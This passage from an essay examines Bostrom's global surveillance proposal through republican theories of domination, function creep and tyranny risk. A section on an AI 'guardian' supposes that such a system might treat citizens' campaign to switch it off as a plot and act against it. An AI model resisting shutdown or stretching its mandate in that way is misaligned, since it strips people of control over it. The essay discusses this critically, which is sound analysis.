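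Westacott considers several reasons not to worry. One is that everyday life will always provide enough temptation, particularly in how people treat their friends and families. This is a good answer for speed cameras, but a weaker one for the tag, which people also wear at home. Another is that the worry resembles Nietzsche's complaint that long periods of peace offer too few chances for heroism. Nobody should want more crime so that people can practise resisting it. A third is that surveillance creates good habits, so that people eventually stop thinking of doing wrong. Drivers who slow down for cameras may come to do so out of habit, and a parent would be glad if mugging old ladies never crossed a child's mind.

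Westacott asks readers to choose between two colleges. Scrutiny College has cameras in every examination room, jams mobile phones and expels students for a single offence. It has less cheating than any other college in the country. Probity College asks students to sign a pledge and then leaves them alone with their exams. Westacott expects most people to prefer Probity, for themselves and for their children. This preference shows that people value being trusted, but it doesn't show which college produces more honest graduates.

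He also thinks that people mind surveillance by the state less than surveillance by a parent or a spouse, because they don't look to the state for moral education. Most would accept closer checks on income to reduce tax evasion. Supporters of a system against mass murder could defend it the same way, since its purpose isn't to judge or improve anyone's character. But unlike a tax inspection, the tag would monitor private moments such as family dinners.

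### What people might gain from being watched

Bostrom also expects benefits. Better surveillance could reduce crime, make harsh punishments unnecessary, and create a climate of trust in which people do business and make friends more freely.

Constant observation could allow shorter prison sentences. If the police catch one burglar in ten and the courts imprison each for 20 months, burglars serve an average of two months per burglary. If cameras let the police catch every burglar, a two-month sentence would give the same average. It might also deter burglars better, since the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the length of the sentence does. People might also trust one another much more. A woman who now stays at home after dark because she is afraid could walk where she liked, and she might think that well worth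 wearing a camera.

A system limited to preventing catastrophes would deter little ordinary crime, since criminals who believed in the limit would carry on as before. Crime would fall only if they doubted it, and then honest people would probably doubt it too and watch what they said. Supporters therefore can't promise both less ordinary crime and uninhibited conversation.

The trust that Bostrom hopes for may be closer to what the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi called assurance. He defined trust as confidence in another person's good intentions, and assurance as confidence that behaving badly wouldn't benefit them. Students at Scrutiny College have assurance that nobody is cheating, but they don't know which of their classmates are honest. Assurance is still useful, for example when a stranger offers you a lift. But the East German evidence suggests that surveillance can damage trust between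 people for years after it ends.

In Bostrom's story about easy nukes, the authorities use paid informers and frequent police raids on people's homes as well as digital monitoring, so neighbours have good reason to suspect one another. If surveillance tags reliably stopped the bombs, governments could dismiss the informers, and much of that suspicion could end. Bostrom also thinks that such policing, together with strong global governance, would make it safe to continue scientific research in a vulnerable world. A biologist might well prefer a camera in her laboratory to a ban on her work. But people would gain these benefits only once someone had invented a weapon to fear. If governments switched the tags on before then, people would still live with the burdens of being watched from the first day.

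## Is a person free if the watcher could stop anything but does not?

A woman who completely trusted the catastrophe-only limit might forget about the tag around her neck. She would read what she liked, criticise the government and go to protests, and no officer would interfere. The people running the system could still interfere if they wanted to, because the cameras can find protesters as well as plotters. Philosophers disagree about whether a power that nobody uses against her makes her less free.

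Under what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. By this standard, a catastrophe-only system reduces the woman's freedom very little. She has to wear the tag, and an officer may occasionally ask her a question, but she can still do almost everything she did before.

The other account is older. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner trace it to the Roman republic, so its supporters are called republicans. Pettit told the magazine *Persuasion* that for the Romans, being free meant not having a "boss". On this view, domination takes away freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination as being subject to someone who can interfere in one's choices more or less at will. In his example, an employer could fire people for speaking for or against the government. If the employer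 lets them speak freely at election time, they are speaking with his permission.

### The kindly master

Republican philosophers often illustrate domination with a slave whose master is kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a master who has a legal right to whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, these slaves would be largely free, and a slave who learned to avoid the whip by reading his master's moods would become freer. Republicans find this absurd because the slave still has a master, even if his life has improved.

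The people under the High-tech Panopticon are not slaves, since nobody owns them and a law limits what officers may do. If independent courts reliably enforced that law, officers could not interfere at will. But if the head of the monitoring stations could drop the limit at any time, it would protect people no better than a kind master's promise protects a slave. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about Britain's lightly governed American colonies, arguing that the power that could take one penny from the colonists could also take their last.

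One objection is that republicans are only describing security against interference under another name. If officers are very unlikely to interfere with the woman, it may not seem to matter whether kindness or the law restrains them. Pettit replies that the aim should be to reduce the master's power over others, not to make him kinder. Both views support firm controls on a permanent system. If each year brought a 1 per cent chance of a ruler who would misuse the system, the chance of at least one such ruler in a century would be 63 per cent.

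Pettit objects most to power over the "basic liberties", such as speaking, associating with others and moving home, which everyone can enjoy at the same time. Releasing a lethal disease could never be one of these, because one person's use of that freedom would end everyone else's. Republicans would therefore have little objection to a device that could stop only such acts. They object to the panopticon because its cameras and drones could also be used against everything else people do.

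The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), applies the kindly master example to the God Machine. The machine acts only against grave wrongs, but he points out that its techniques could control people's motives in general. He concludes that it dominates its subjects and removes "their freedom altogether", not just their freedom to fall. As Pugh notes, on this view even law-abiding people under the machine lack a valuable freedom. They remain in its power even when it does nothing, as a slave remains in the power of a master who never uses the whip.

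"Altogether" is too strong, since republicans usually treat domination as a matter of degree. The claim is also stronger for the God Machine than for the panopticon, whose officers can't change what people think, so people can still resent them and organise against them.

Harris compared the God Machine to slavery, and Persson and Savulescu replied that it restricts people only a little, as laws do. This answers a complaint about how much the machine interferes, but Sparrow objects to how much it could interfere. The comparison with laws helps answer his objection only if people control the machine as citizens control their laws.

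Sparrow accepts Persson and Savulescu's argument that other values could in theory outweigh the lost freedom, but he worries about who would run such a technology. If people are too flawed to be trusted with the weapons they already have, it is hard to see why they should be trusted with a machine for controlling minds. A government could safely have that power only in a country with strong democratic institutions and citizens able to resist demagogues, and Sparrow suspects that such a country wouldn't need it. That suspicion doesn't work against Bostrom's argument, because even a model democracy could contain one man with a flask of a lethal pathogen.

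### Who could change the rules?

Harris asked how the God Machine would be "regulated, challenged, or even reviewed". The elected assembly that Persson and Savulescu describe could review borderline acts, but the machine would prevent the assembly from changing the permanent lists.

Whether the assembly makes the machine's power acceptable depends on what counts as controlling that power. Some republicans think a power is controlled if effective rules that everyone knows constrain it. Others, including Pettit, think the people subject to the power must control it themselves. The assembly meets both standards for borderline acts, but the permanent lists meet only the first.

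Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over her, but he isn't her master, because he is following her instructions and she can end the arrangement with a day's notice. The arrangement would look very different if she had told him never to return the key and his grandchildren were still refusing to give it to hers. People born a century after someone wrote the permanent lists would be in the position of Andrea's grandchildren.

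Some constitutions also contain permanent rules. Germany's forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, and the Constitutional Court could declare such an amendment void if parliament passed it. But members of parliament could still propose the amendment, argue for it, vote for it and criticise the judges afterwards. The God Machine would be the lawmakers' master rather than a constitutional check on them, because it would change an assembly member's mind before she could cast her vote, and nobody would know that it had interfered.

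The panopticon could be set up so that judges can strike down a law that widens its powers, or so that its officers can arrest legislators who try to narrow them.

Persson and Savulescu are wrong to call Hitler's rise to power a democratic election when they cite it in defence of the permanent lists. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in 1933, after his party had won about a third of the vote in the last free election. The parliament that then gave him dictatorial powers met without its Communist members, who were under arrest, in hiding or abroad. This history is a good reason to make limits on rulers hard to remove, but not to make a ruler's powers permanent.

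The white list is a limit of this kind, because it names acts that the machine may never block. The black list gives the machine a permanent power to intervene. This power seems harmless while it covers only killing and torturing innocent people, since nobody is likely to regret banning those acts. But a system that had to intercept catastrophes early would also need a list of forbidden preparations, and some of these could later become valuable. A laboratory technique useful only for a weapon might become the best way to make a vaccine ten years later. A sensible constitution would therefore entrench the white list and let the assembly revise the list of preparations.

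### Nowhere else to go

Pettit calls a state's power to keep people inside its borders "corralling power". A constitutional right to leave can remove this power. The right also helps those who stay, because a government that treats people badly may lose its doctors and engineers, and exiles can publish what people at home are afraid to say.

A global surveillance system could not offer a right to leave, because there would be nowhere outside it. Pettit doesn't think people are dominated just because everyone has to live under some state, since he regards this as a historical necessity rather than the result of any state's power. But a worldwide system of tags would exist because particular people had decided to build it, and they could decide to keep it.

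Part of the option to leave could survive if each country ran its own monitoring stations to a common standard. The woman could then move from a country whose officers abused their power to one where they didn't, though never to one without tags. Bostrom's argument requires every country to stop its plotters, though one organisation needn't do all the watching. It also requires some power that can make reluctant countries take part, and nobody could emigrate to escape that power.

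### A guardian without officers

If the danger comes from human officers, one response is to use an AI instead. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2012 article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* discusses an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over large numbers of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel would make it strongly reluctant to change its own goals or do anything a large majority of people would oppose.

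A software guardian would have no bored officers watching their neighbours or officials selling recordings, but it would also have nobody who could refuse an order. On 9 November 1989, as crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall, the Stasi officer Harald Jäger opened the Bornholmer Strasse crossing without permission from his superiors. If the system had human staff, a ruler who wanted to turn the panopticon against the public might need some 370,000 officers to cooperate, even if the software flagged each person only once a year. This is a weak safeguard, since most would probably obey, but software alone would carry out the new order everywhere at once.

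Removing the officers also leaves open who is in charge. If a few engineers or ministers can change the AI's instructions, they dominate everyone else. If nobody can change the instructions, people have to live with every mistake in them. If the AI can change them itself, it is the master. Pettit's definition of an agent would probably include such an AI, since he requires only that a system can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of the world.

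Harris thinks the God Machine would change its own instructions. He argues that any machine worthy of the name would have to think for itself, so nobody could rely on it to follow its programme. He imagines it concluding that beauty and bodily pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineering all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure, without their ever knowing what they were missing.

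This example is far-fetched, and an AI can work out how to achieve a goal without rejecting it. A chess program finds moves its makers never imagined, but it still plays to win. A more realistic worry is that the guardian would keep its goal but interpret it too broadly. If voters were about to switch it off, it might calculate that a shutdown would make a catastrophe more likely and treat their campaign as part of a plot. One of Goertzel's proposed goals carries a similar risk, because it would have the AI prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.

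A guardian with a narrower job would have less room to do this. Pettit contrasts a local council with the lifeguards it hires. The council works out its own plans for any danger to the public, while the lifeguards have a ready plan for each of a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp. An AI that looked only for three known weapons, and had a fixed response to each, would be like the lifeguards. But Bostrom wants protection against weapons nobody has foreseen, which requires something more like the council. The more general the protection, the more the guardian has to judge for itself what counts as a threat. Pettit says that even lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

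### The destroyer as a master

The republican account also gives a strong argument for prevention. Pettit thinks that even a mugger can dominate someone, because a chance opportunity gives him momentary power over his victim. A man who could release a disease that killed billions would have power over nearly everyone at once. By the reasoning of the kindly master example, it wouldn't matter that he was gentle and had no intention of releasing the disease, because other people's lives would still depend on his choice.

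This argument is stronger than Bostrom's in one respect, because it does not depend on some people wanting to destroy civilization. If anybody could build a doomsday weapon at home, everybody would be at the mercy of everybody else, even if nobody wanted to use one. Republican theorists think that good laws create freedom by removing powers of this kind. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. If people in that world refused all prevention in the name of freedom, they would avoid the watcher's power but remain subject to the power of billions of other people.

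Not all republicans would accept this. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke argues that a mugger's passing advantage counts as domination only if social structures support it. On her view, the man with the disease is a deadly threat but does not dominate anyone, whereas a permanent official system of surveillance could well do so. Governments would still have to stop him, but to save lives rather than to end domination.

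The argument also applies only once the weapon exists. Pettit counts a power as domination only if someone already has it, not if they might acquire it. He adds that people must know about a power to have it. In Bostrom's story about easy nukes, people had long owned glass, metal and batteries, but this gave nobody power over a city until someone discovered how to make a bomb from them.

A panopticon built before such a discovery would therefore subject everyone to an actual power to protect them from a possible one. Pettit accepts that possible domination is a concern in proportion to its likelihood, so governments could have reason to prepare. But distributing the tags and leaving them switched off wouldn't avoid the problem, because a ruler who could switch them on at will would already have the power. If Bostrom is right that governments might get only a few days' warning, they would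 have to choose between accepting this domination early and risking acting too late.

### Making the system less of a master

Once a doomsday weapon existed, people would need protection both from its potential users and from the system that stopped them. Republican political thinkers have worked on the second problem for centuries, because every state that protects people from one another could also oppress them. Their usual remedies are laws that apply equally to all, divided powers, elections, and ways for anyone to challenge official decisions.

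Equal treatment would mean that ministers and officers wore tags too, and that the same behaviour led to the same response whoever the wearer was. Pettit suggests a "tough-luck test" for decisions that go against someone. If the police arrest an innocent biologist, she should have good reason to think she was unlucky, not that somebody in power wanted to harm her. Independent auditors could check this by running the software again on her recordings, with her name, face and political remarks removed. If it still flagged her, she was probably unlucky; otherwise she would have grounds for a complaint.

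To challenge a decision, people also need to know the reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common republican view that officials must give reasons open to public debate, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and impartial forums must hear the objections. The panopticon could not fully meet the first condition, because publishing exactly what triggers an alarm would teach plotters what to avoid. The government could publish the number of false alarms and the kinds of harm it was looking for, and show the detailed rules to judges and to lawyers with security clearance.

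A harder problem is that democratic control depends on people being able to organise. Citizens hold a government to account by voting, protesting, forming parties and talking to journalists. If the tags recorded all their planning, officials who wanted to keep their power could learn of every challenge in advance. One answer would be to let some people take their tags off. If 100,000 legislators, judges and journalists did so, and one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the group would have about a 1 in 10 chance of including at least one such person. Some governments might accept that risk, but a journalist's source could be anyone, so protecting all possible sources would mean exempting everybody.

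The alternative is to keep recording but stop officials from listening, for example with technical controls that require several independent institutions to agree before anyone can open a file. This would reduce domination in Pettit's sense, because it would limit what officials could do, not just what they were likely to do.

The public would also need to be able to dismiss whoever ran the system. Elections or an expiry date would not ensure this, because people who believed that switching off the tags would soon kill them could hardly vote to do so. The operators could exploit that fear to demand more money or wider powers. Having several operators, each able to take over another's work, would reduce this leverage, because voters could replace one without losing their protection.

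## Would the system stay limited to catastrophes?

Bostrom expects the High-tech Panopticon to pay for itself by helping the police with ordinary crime, which a catastrophe-only limit would forbid. Under that limit, governments would spend about $1 trillion a year on cameras that film nearly every murder, but would have to withhold the footage from detectives.

A simple calculation suggests that governments would be strongly tempted to drop the limit. If the system stopped all of the roughly 458,000 murders committed worldwide each year, it would cost about $2.4 million per life saved. US transport regulators value preventing a death at more than $13 million, so by their standard the system would be worth buying to prevent murder alone. And once governments had paid for it to prevent catastrophes, stopping a murder would take only the responding officers' time.

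### How the purpose spreads

Function creep is the use of a power or database for purposes other than those it was created for. In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and wearable token for tracing people exposed to Covid-19, and ministers said the government would use the data only for that. In January 2021 they admitted that ordinary criminal law let the police obtain the data, and that the police had already done so in a murder investigation. Parliament then passed a law limiting police use of the data to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. Nobody had set out to build a police database, but once such records exist, it is hard to tell a victim's family that the police are not allowed to search them, even if they might help solve the case.

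The panopticon's officers would face this pressure every day. An attempt to devastate civilization might come once a decade or never, while about 1,250 murders would happen each day. For most of their careers, officers who obeyed the limit would watch crimes without stopping them and have no catastrophe to prevent.

Each extension would also seem small compared with the one before. A legislature that had added murder to the list could hardly leave out rape, and then kidnapping would be difficult to exclude. Bostrom foresees some of this. In a note on what might lead societies to accept more intrusive surveillance, he mentions preventing things that cause public outrage, such as child abuse and small-scale terrorism, and, for authoritarian regimes, suppressing political opposition.

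Many of these extensions would save lives, so people would find them hard to resist. But the process has no natural stopping place, and a system able to intercept a kidnapping can also intercept a strike. Suppose a country holds an election every four years, and each new government has a 5 per cent chance of loosening the limit. The limit then has a 28 per cent chance of surviving 25 elections, or 100 years. If the chance of loosening is 1 per cent each time, the limit's chance of surviving rises to 78 per cent.

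The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, estimated that 72 per cent of humanity lived in autocracies in 2024. A global system would need the cooperation of those governments, and few of them have courts or elections that could limit their surveillance to preventing catastrophes.

### Secret searches in two countries

The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, explicitly allowed judges to let federal agents search a home secretly and tell the occupant later. Supporters presented the Act as a defence against terrorism, but only 51 of the 11,129 requests under this power in 2013, about 0.5 per cent, concerned terrorism. Common Dreams (2014) reported these figures from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

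U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* lists 16,987 requests for such warrants in the year to September 2023. Judges refused 73 of them. Drug offences accounted for 72 per cent of the warrants, the same share U.S. Courts reported for 2019. Fraud accounted for 6 per cent, weapons for 5 per cent, and all other crimes, including terrorism, for the remaining 17 per cent.

This is a less straightforward case of function creep than critics suggest. Fear of terrorism helped get the provision through Congress, and federal agents then used it mainly against drug dealers. But the provision never mentioned terrorism, so the agents didn't exceed a limit Congress had set. Some courts had also allowed secret searches before 2001.

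Australia did limit similar warrants to terrorism offences that carry at least seven years in prison, and the limit seems to have held. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Report to the Attorney-General on agencies’ compliance with Part IAAA* (2024), the federal police obtained one warrant in the first half of 2023. The ombudsman, an independent official, must inspect their records at least once every six months. The ombudsman's main concern was that the police used the power so rarely that officers might not know how to use it, and that they had taken almost 12 months to approve a guide. Even after adjusting for the United States having about 13 times as many people, its agents requested several hundred times as many warrants.

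If nobody requests a search warrant, it produces no evidence that anyone might be tempted to use. Germany's motorway toll is a harder test of whether limits hold, because its cameras and onboard devices already recorded lorries' movements. The toll law barred the police from using those records, even for serious crimes. That limit held even when a lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles over several years. Investigators had to set up their own number-plate readers along the motorways, and they caught him in 2013.

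The limit held partly because the police could build another database. In 2009, the Australian state of New South Wales also allowed its own police to use covert search warrants for a range of serious crimes. A limit on one system is easier to keep if investigators can get evidence another way. The panopticon would record so much that they would rarely have an alternative as good.

### Messages the government already holds

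Section 702, the American programme for collecting foreigners' calls and emails, is a closer parallel, because the government already has the data and the dispute is about who may search it. The programme also collects the messages of Americans who write to its foreign targets, and FBI staff can search the collected data for an American's name or email address. A court ruling that the government released in 2023 revealed that they had searched for 133 people arrested around the time of the protests over George Floyd's murder and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although neither search had much to do with foreign spying.

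The FBI then tightened its rules, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in April 2024. That law also largely ended the FBI's power to search the data solely for evidence of a crime. It left exceptions for emergencies and for material that prosecutors must disclose in court cases. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* shows how far searches for Americans fell:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
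|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 94 per cent fall between 2022 and 2025 is good evidence that function creep can be reversed. The reversal required a court that read the FBI's records, a government willing to publish the ruling, and a Congress that had to renew the programme every few years or let it lapse.

The same 2024 law also widened the programme's scope. The government had used it to collect intelligence on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments, and Congress added the international drug trade, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. The surveillance court rejected the government's first application in February 2025 because the safeguards for Americans were not strict enough, and approved an amended version in April.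 The number of foreign targets rose by a fifth that year, to 349,823, though ODNI doesn't say how much of the rise came from drug cases.

Congress had a serious reason to extend a power originally justified by the threat of terrorism. About 80,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2024, far more than terrorism kills in almost any year.

### When the definition stretches

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform shows that a government can widen a surveillance system without changing its official purpose. Police use the platform in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. It grew out of a counterterrorism campaign that began in 2014, after attacks had killed dozens of people. It combines records from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and sends officers the names of people to investigate.

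Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app of Xinjiang's police surveillance platform in 2019 and found that it directed police towards people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided their own front doors or seldom spoke to their neighbours. The app also treated using WhatsApp as suspicious. According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706, together about two thirds of those flagged.

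In Xinjiang, the official target was still terrorism and extremism, but the authorities had expanded the list of warning signs to include everyday behavior. A system limited to catastrophes could be abused in the same way, because someone has to decide which preparations point to a catastrophe, and both plotters and dissidents meet privately and avoid being overheard. China had no independent courts to stop the police, so Xinjiang is evidence of what a repressive state can do with such a system, but not of what every state would do.

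### Governments and AI in 2025 and 2026

Surveillance technology no longer limits what officials can monitor, because they can change what the software searches for by typing a different question. Software that can search the world's video for someone growing a pathogen can also search it for someone printing leaflets, and only the law would prevent that.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and extended police use of face recognition to minor offences, so that officers could identify and fine people who marched anyway. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later announced that they would take no action against ordinary participants. Axios also reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The stated purpose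 was to fight terrorism, but the plan involved using the software to monitor political opinions.

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a supplier could impose a limit on a government. The US Defense Department was using models from the AI company Anthropic and wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, saying that its contracts had never included either. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal.

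The department would have lost little by accepting the condition if mass surveillance was both illegal and unwanted, but a lot of surveillance is legal. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a US senator in 2021 that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine such purchases into detailed profiles of millions of people. What "any lawful purpose" allows also changes whenever lawmakers change the law. Still, the department had a fair point about who should decide, since voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. Anthropic later said that private companies should have no part in operational decisions, and that its two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use.

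The government responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordering federal agencies to stop dealing with it. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that this was illegal. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) describes the decision as a finding that the Department of Defense had punished the company for protected speech. The ruling protects a supplier that refuses, but it doesn't preserve the limit, because the Pentagon can still choose a different AI provider, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. A company's refusal therefore restrains a government only while no capable rival will agree to its terms.

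### Turnkey totalitarianism

In function creep, a government gradually finds new uses for a system. A worse possibility is that a new ruler takes over the whole system at once. Bostrom calls a surveillance system with this potential "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would find it ready to use. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant and, for many years, always use lawfully. Sanchez worries that such cameras would be hard to remove, and far too powerful in the hands of people who would use them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

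People who later take control of a surveillance system could misuse it, as happened with population registers in the Netherlands. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept thorough registers of their residents, including each person's religion, for ordinary administration. The democratic officials who designed the registers did not misuse them, but after the German invasion of 1940, the occupiers used them to help find Jews. They murdered about three quarters of the 140,000 Jews in the country, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians also point to other causes of this difference, but members of the Dutch resistance thought the records dangerous enough to blow up the Amsterdam registry in 1943.

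A register only gives a ruler people's addresses, and he still needs men to knock on their doors. In 1989 the Stasi employed about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 East Germans. At that ratio, a world government would need 44 million. The panopticon might need only 370,000 officers, or one for every 22,000 people, if its software flagged each person once a year. A ruler would have far fewer subordinates to pay and to fear. If drones and AI replaced the officers too, he would need the cooperation of few people besides those who maintained the machines.

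Rulers also fall to revolts, which the panopticon would be very good at preventing. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006 and found that every campaign in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population took an active part had succeeded, though later research found exceptions. But a movement of that size starts with a few people talking, and a system that can pick out one plotter among a million people can find them before many others join.

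Rulers would also have a motive to use the system against dissent. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a state can keep preventing catastrophes only if it stays in power, so it would come to treat dissent as a danger to its mission. The catastrophe-only limit might not forbid this, because officials, like an AI guardian, could treat a campaign to abolish the system as preparation for a catastrophe.

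In a note, Bostrom considers whether rulers with an AI police force might kill a large part of their own population. At present such killing usually backfires because it provokes revolts and wrecks the economy. Robots could suppress resistance and replace the workers. But Bostrom thinks the same technology would usually also weaken the motive. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not need to kill people to stay in power, and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living at little cost to the ruler. Such a tyranny might therefore kill fewer people than those of the twentieth century but last much longer.

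Any estimate of how long such a regime could last is a guess. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that past totalitarian states changed partly because their leaders died and were replaced by less committed successors, and partly because freer and richer neighbouring countries showed people what they were missing. A worldwide regime would have no neighbours. Caplan offered, as a guess, a 5 per cent chance that one would arise in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

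### Could repression create more attackers?

Surveillance might also increase the threat it is meant to prevent. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually grows into something close to totalitarianism, repression drives more people into the apocalyptic residual, and the larger residual then seems to require still more surveillance.

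He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and years later invites an alien civilization to invade Earth.

A character in a novel is weak evidence, and even in the novel her main ally is an American billionaire whose hatred of humanity comes from radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo also grew up in democratic Japan. The idea gets some support from research on real terrorists by the economist Alan Krueger, who found that international terrorists come disproportionately from countries with few civil liberties. But most of them want to defeat a particular enemy, and someone who hates his government has no obvious reason to kill the people living under it.

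The circle matters less if the system works well. If the system stopped 99.99 per cent of attempts, repression would have to multiply the number of attackers by 10,000 before more attacks succeeded than with no system at all. A smaller increase could still be serious. If 8,000 people each tried once to use a weapon that could destroy civilization, civilization would have a 45 per cent chance of surviving under such a system. With 16,000 attackers, the chance would fall to 20 per cent. A system that stopped only half of all attempts would achieve nothing if it doubled the number of attackers, so the worst case is a harshly repressive government whose surveillance misses many attempts.

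Ćirković concludes that governments should work against totalitarian movements and try to win back people those movements have radicalised. But he accepts that the panopticon might be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

### Building it before the emergency

Bostrom grants that a well-meant system could end in tyranny. His first reply is that refusing to build one might be more dangerous. If cities were destroyed before any system was ready, frightened governments would improvise one with little thought for safeguards. Building one carefully in a calm period might make that unnecessary, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny.

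The history of secret searches gives him some support, since Congress passed the Patriot Act in a hurry and did not limit secret search warrants to terrorism. But Australia wrote its narrow version in 2014, amid alarm about the Islamic State group, so legislators can set careful limits even when they are frightened. He also assumes that the careful system would replace the panicked one. If the careful system missed an attack, the public might demand a harsher one on top of it. Bostrom himself warns that a project could go wrong during implementation, that flaws might appear only after a period of normal use, and that even a system that worked as intended could lead others to copy it without its democratic safeguards.

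His second reply is that governments could build the system in advance and keep it on standby, because a few days' warning would leave no time to build it. They could use only a small part of its power until they needed the rest. Independent institutions might each hold part of the key, if engineers could make this arrangement secure.

Keeping the system on standby would spare people most of the daily burden of being watched, but it would make the system less reliable. Software that had never monitored eight billion people would have to do so almost perfectly in its first week. It would also have no record of what a suspect had said or bought over the previous year, which might be the only thing that distinguished him from his neighbours.

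Deciding when to switch the system on would be even harder. If somebody discovers an easy way to kill a billion people, the government can't publish the details without spreading them, so the public would have to trust that the emergency was real. In 2003 the American and British governments went to war over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, relying largely on intelligence that voters could not check. A ruler who wanted total control would only have to announce that scientists had found something too dangerous to describe. Judges and scientists with security clearance could examine the claim, but they would have only days to do it, and they would know that wrongly rejecting it could allow a catastrophe.

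It is also unclear when anyone would switch the system off. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and ended it two years later, just after moving several of its powers into ordinary law. That threat had some chance of fading, but Bostrom thinks some vulnerabilities may never close. A government facing one of those could truthfully say every year that the emergency continued.

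### Weighing devastation against tyranny

Bostrom's last reply is that even if the system did increase the risk of tyranny, the protection might be worth it. This can be written as a condition. The system is worth having only if

chance of devastation × share prevented > added chance of lasting tyranny × how bad tyranny is relative to devastation

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of devastation over the next century without the system, and the system would remove 80 per cent of that risk but add a 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. The left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.05 times the badness of tyranny relative to devastation, so they are equal when tyranny is 1.6 times as bad as devastation. If tyranny is worse than that, the system does more harm than good. If it is less bad, the system passes this test but must still justify its cost and the loss of privacy, which the formula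 leaves out.

These percentages are invented, and the answer moves a great deal when they change:

| Chance of devastation | Share prevented | Added chance of tyranny | The system fails if tyranny is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 1.6 times devastation |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 8 times devastation |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 0.8 times devastation |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 0.16 times devastation |

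The share prevented refers to catastrophes, not attempts. In the case with 8,000 attackers, where one successful attack is enough, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would prevent almost no catastrophes, so nearly any added risk of tyranny would be too much.

Bostrom's point about calm and panic affects the third column. Suppose that, without the careful system, there is a 3 per cent chance that governments would build a crude one in a crisis and that it would end in lasting tyranny. If the careful system removes that risk but carries a 5 per cent risk of its own, it adds only 2 percentage points, and the break-even point rises from 1.6 to 4. If its own risk were below 3 per cent, it would make tyranny less likely, and the comparison would favour it however bad tyranny was.

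Whether lasting tyranny is more than 1.6 times as bad as devastation depends mainly on how long the tyranny lasts. A catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold that killed 1.2 billion people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years, would destroy 48 billion years of life. If tyranny made each year a tenth worse for eight billion people, it would do harm equivalent to losing 0.8 billion years of life annually. It would match the catastrophe after 60 years and be 1.6 times as bad after 96. This ignores the suffering of the catastrophe's survivors and anyone the tyrants killed. On these figures, the system would still be worth having if the tyranny lasted 69 years, as the Soviet Union did, but not if it lasted well over a century.

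Humanity could probably recover from a catastrophe at the threshold. Losing 15 per cent of the world's people would return the population to about its level in 2010. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but the population eventually recovered and Europe became far richer than before. A permanent tyranny allows no recovery, so the harm keeps growing for as long as people live under it.

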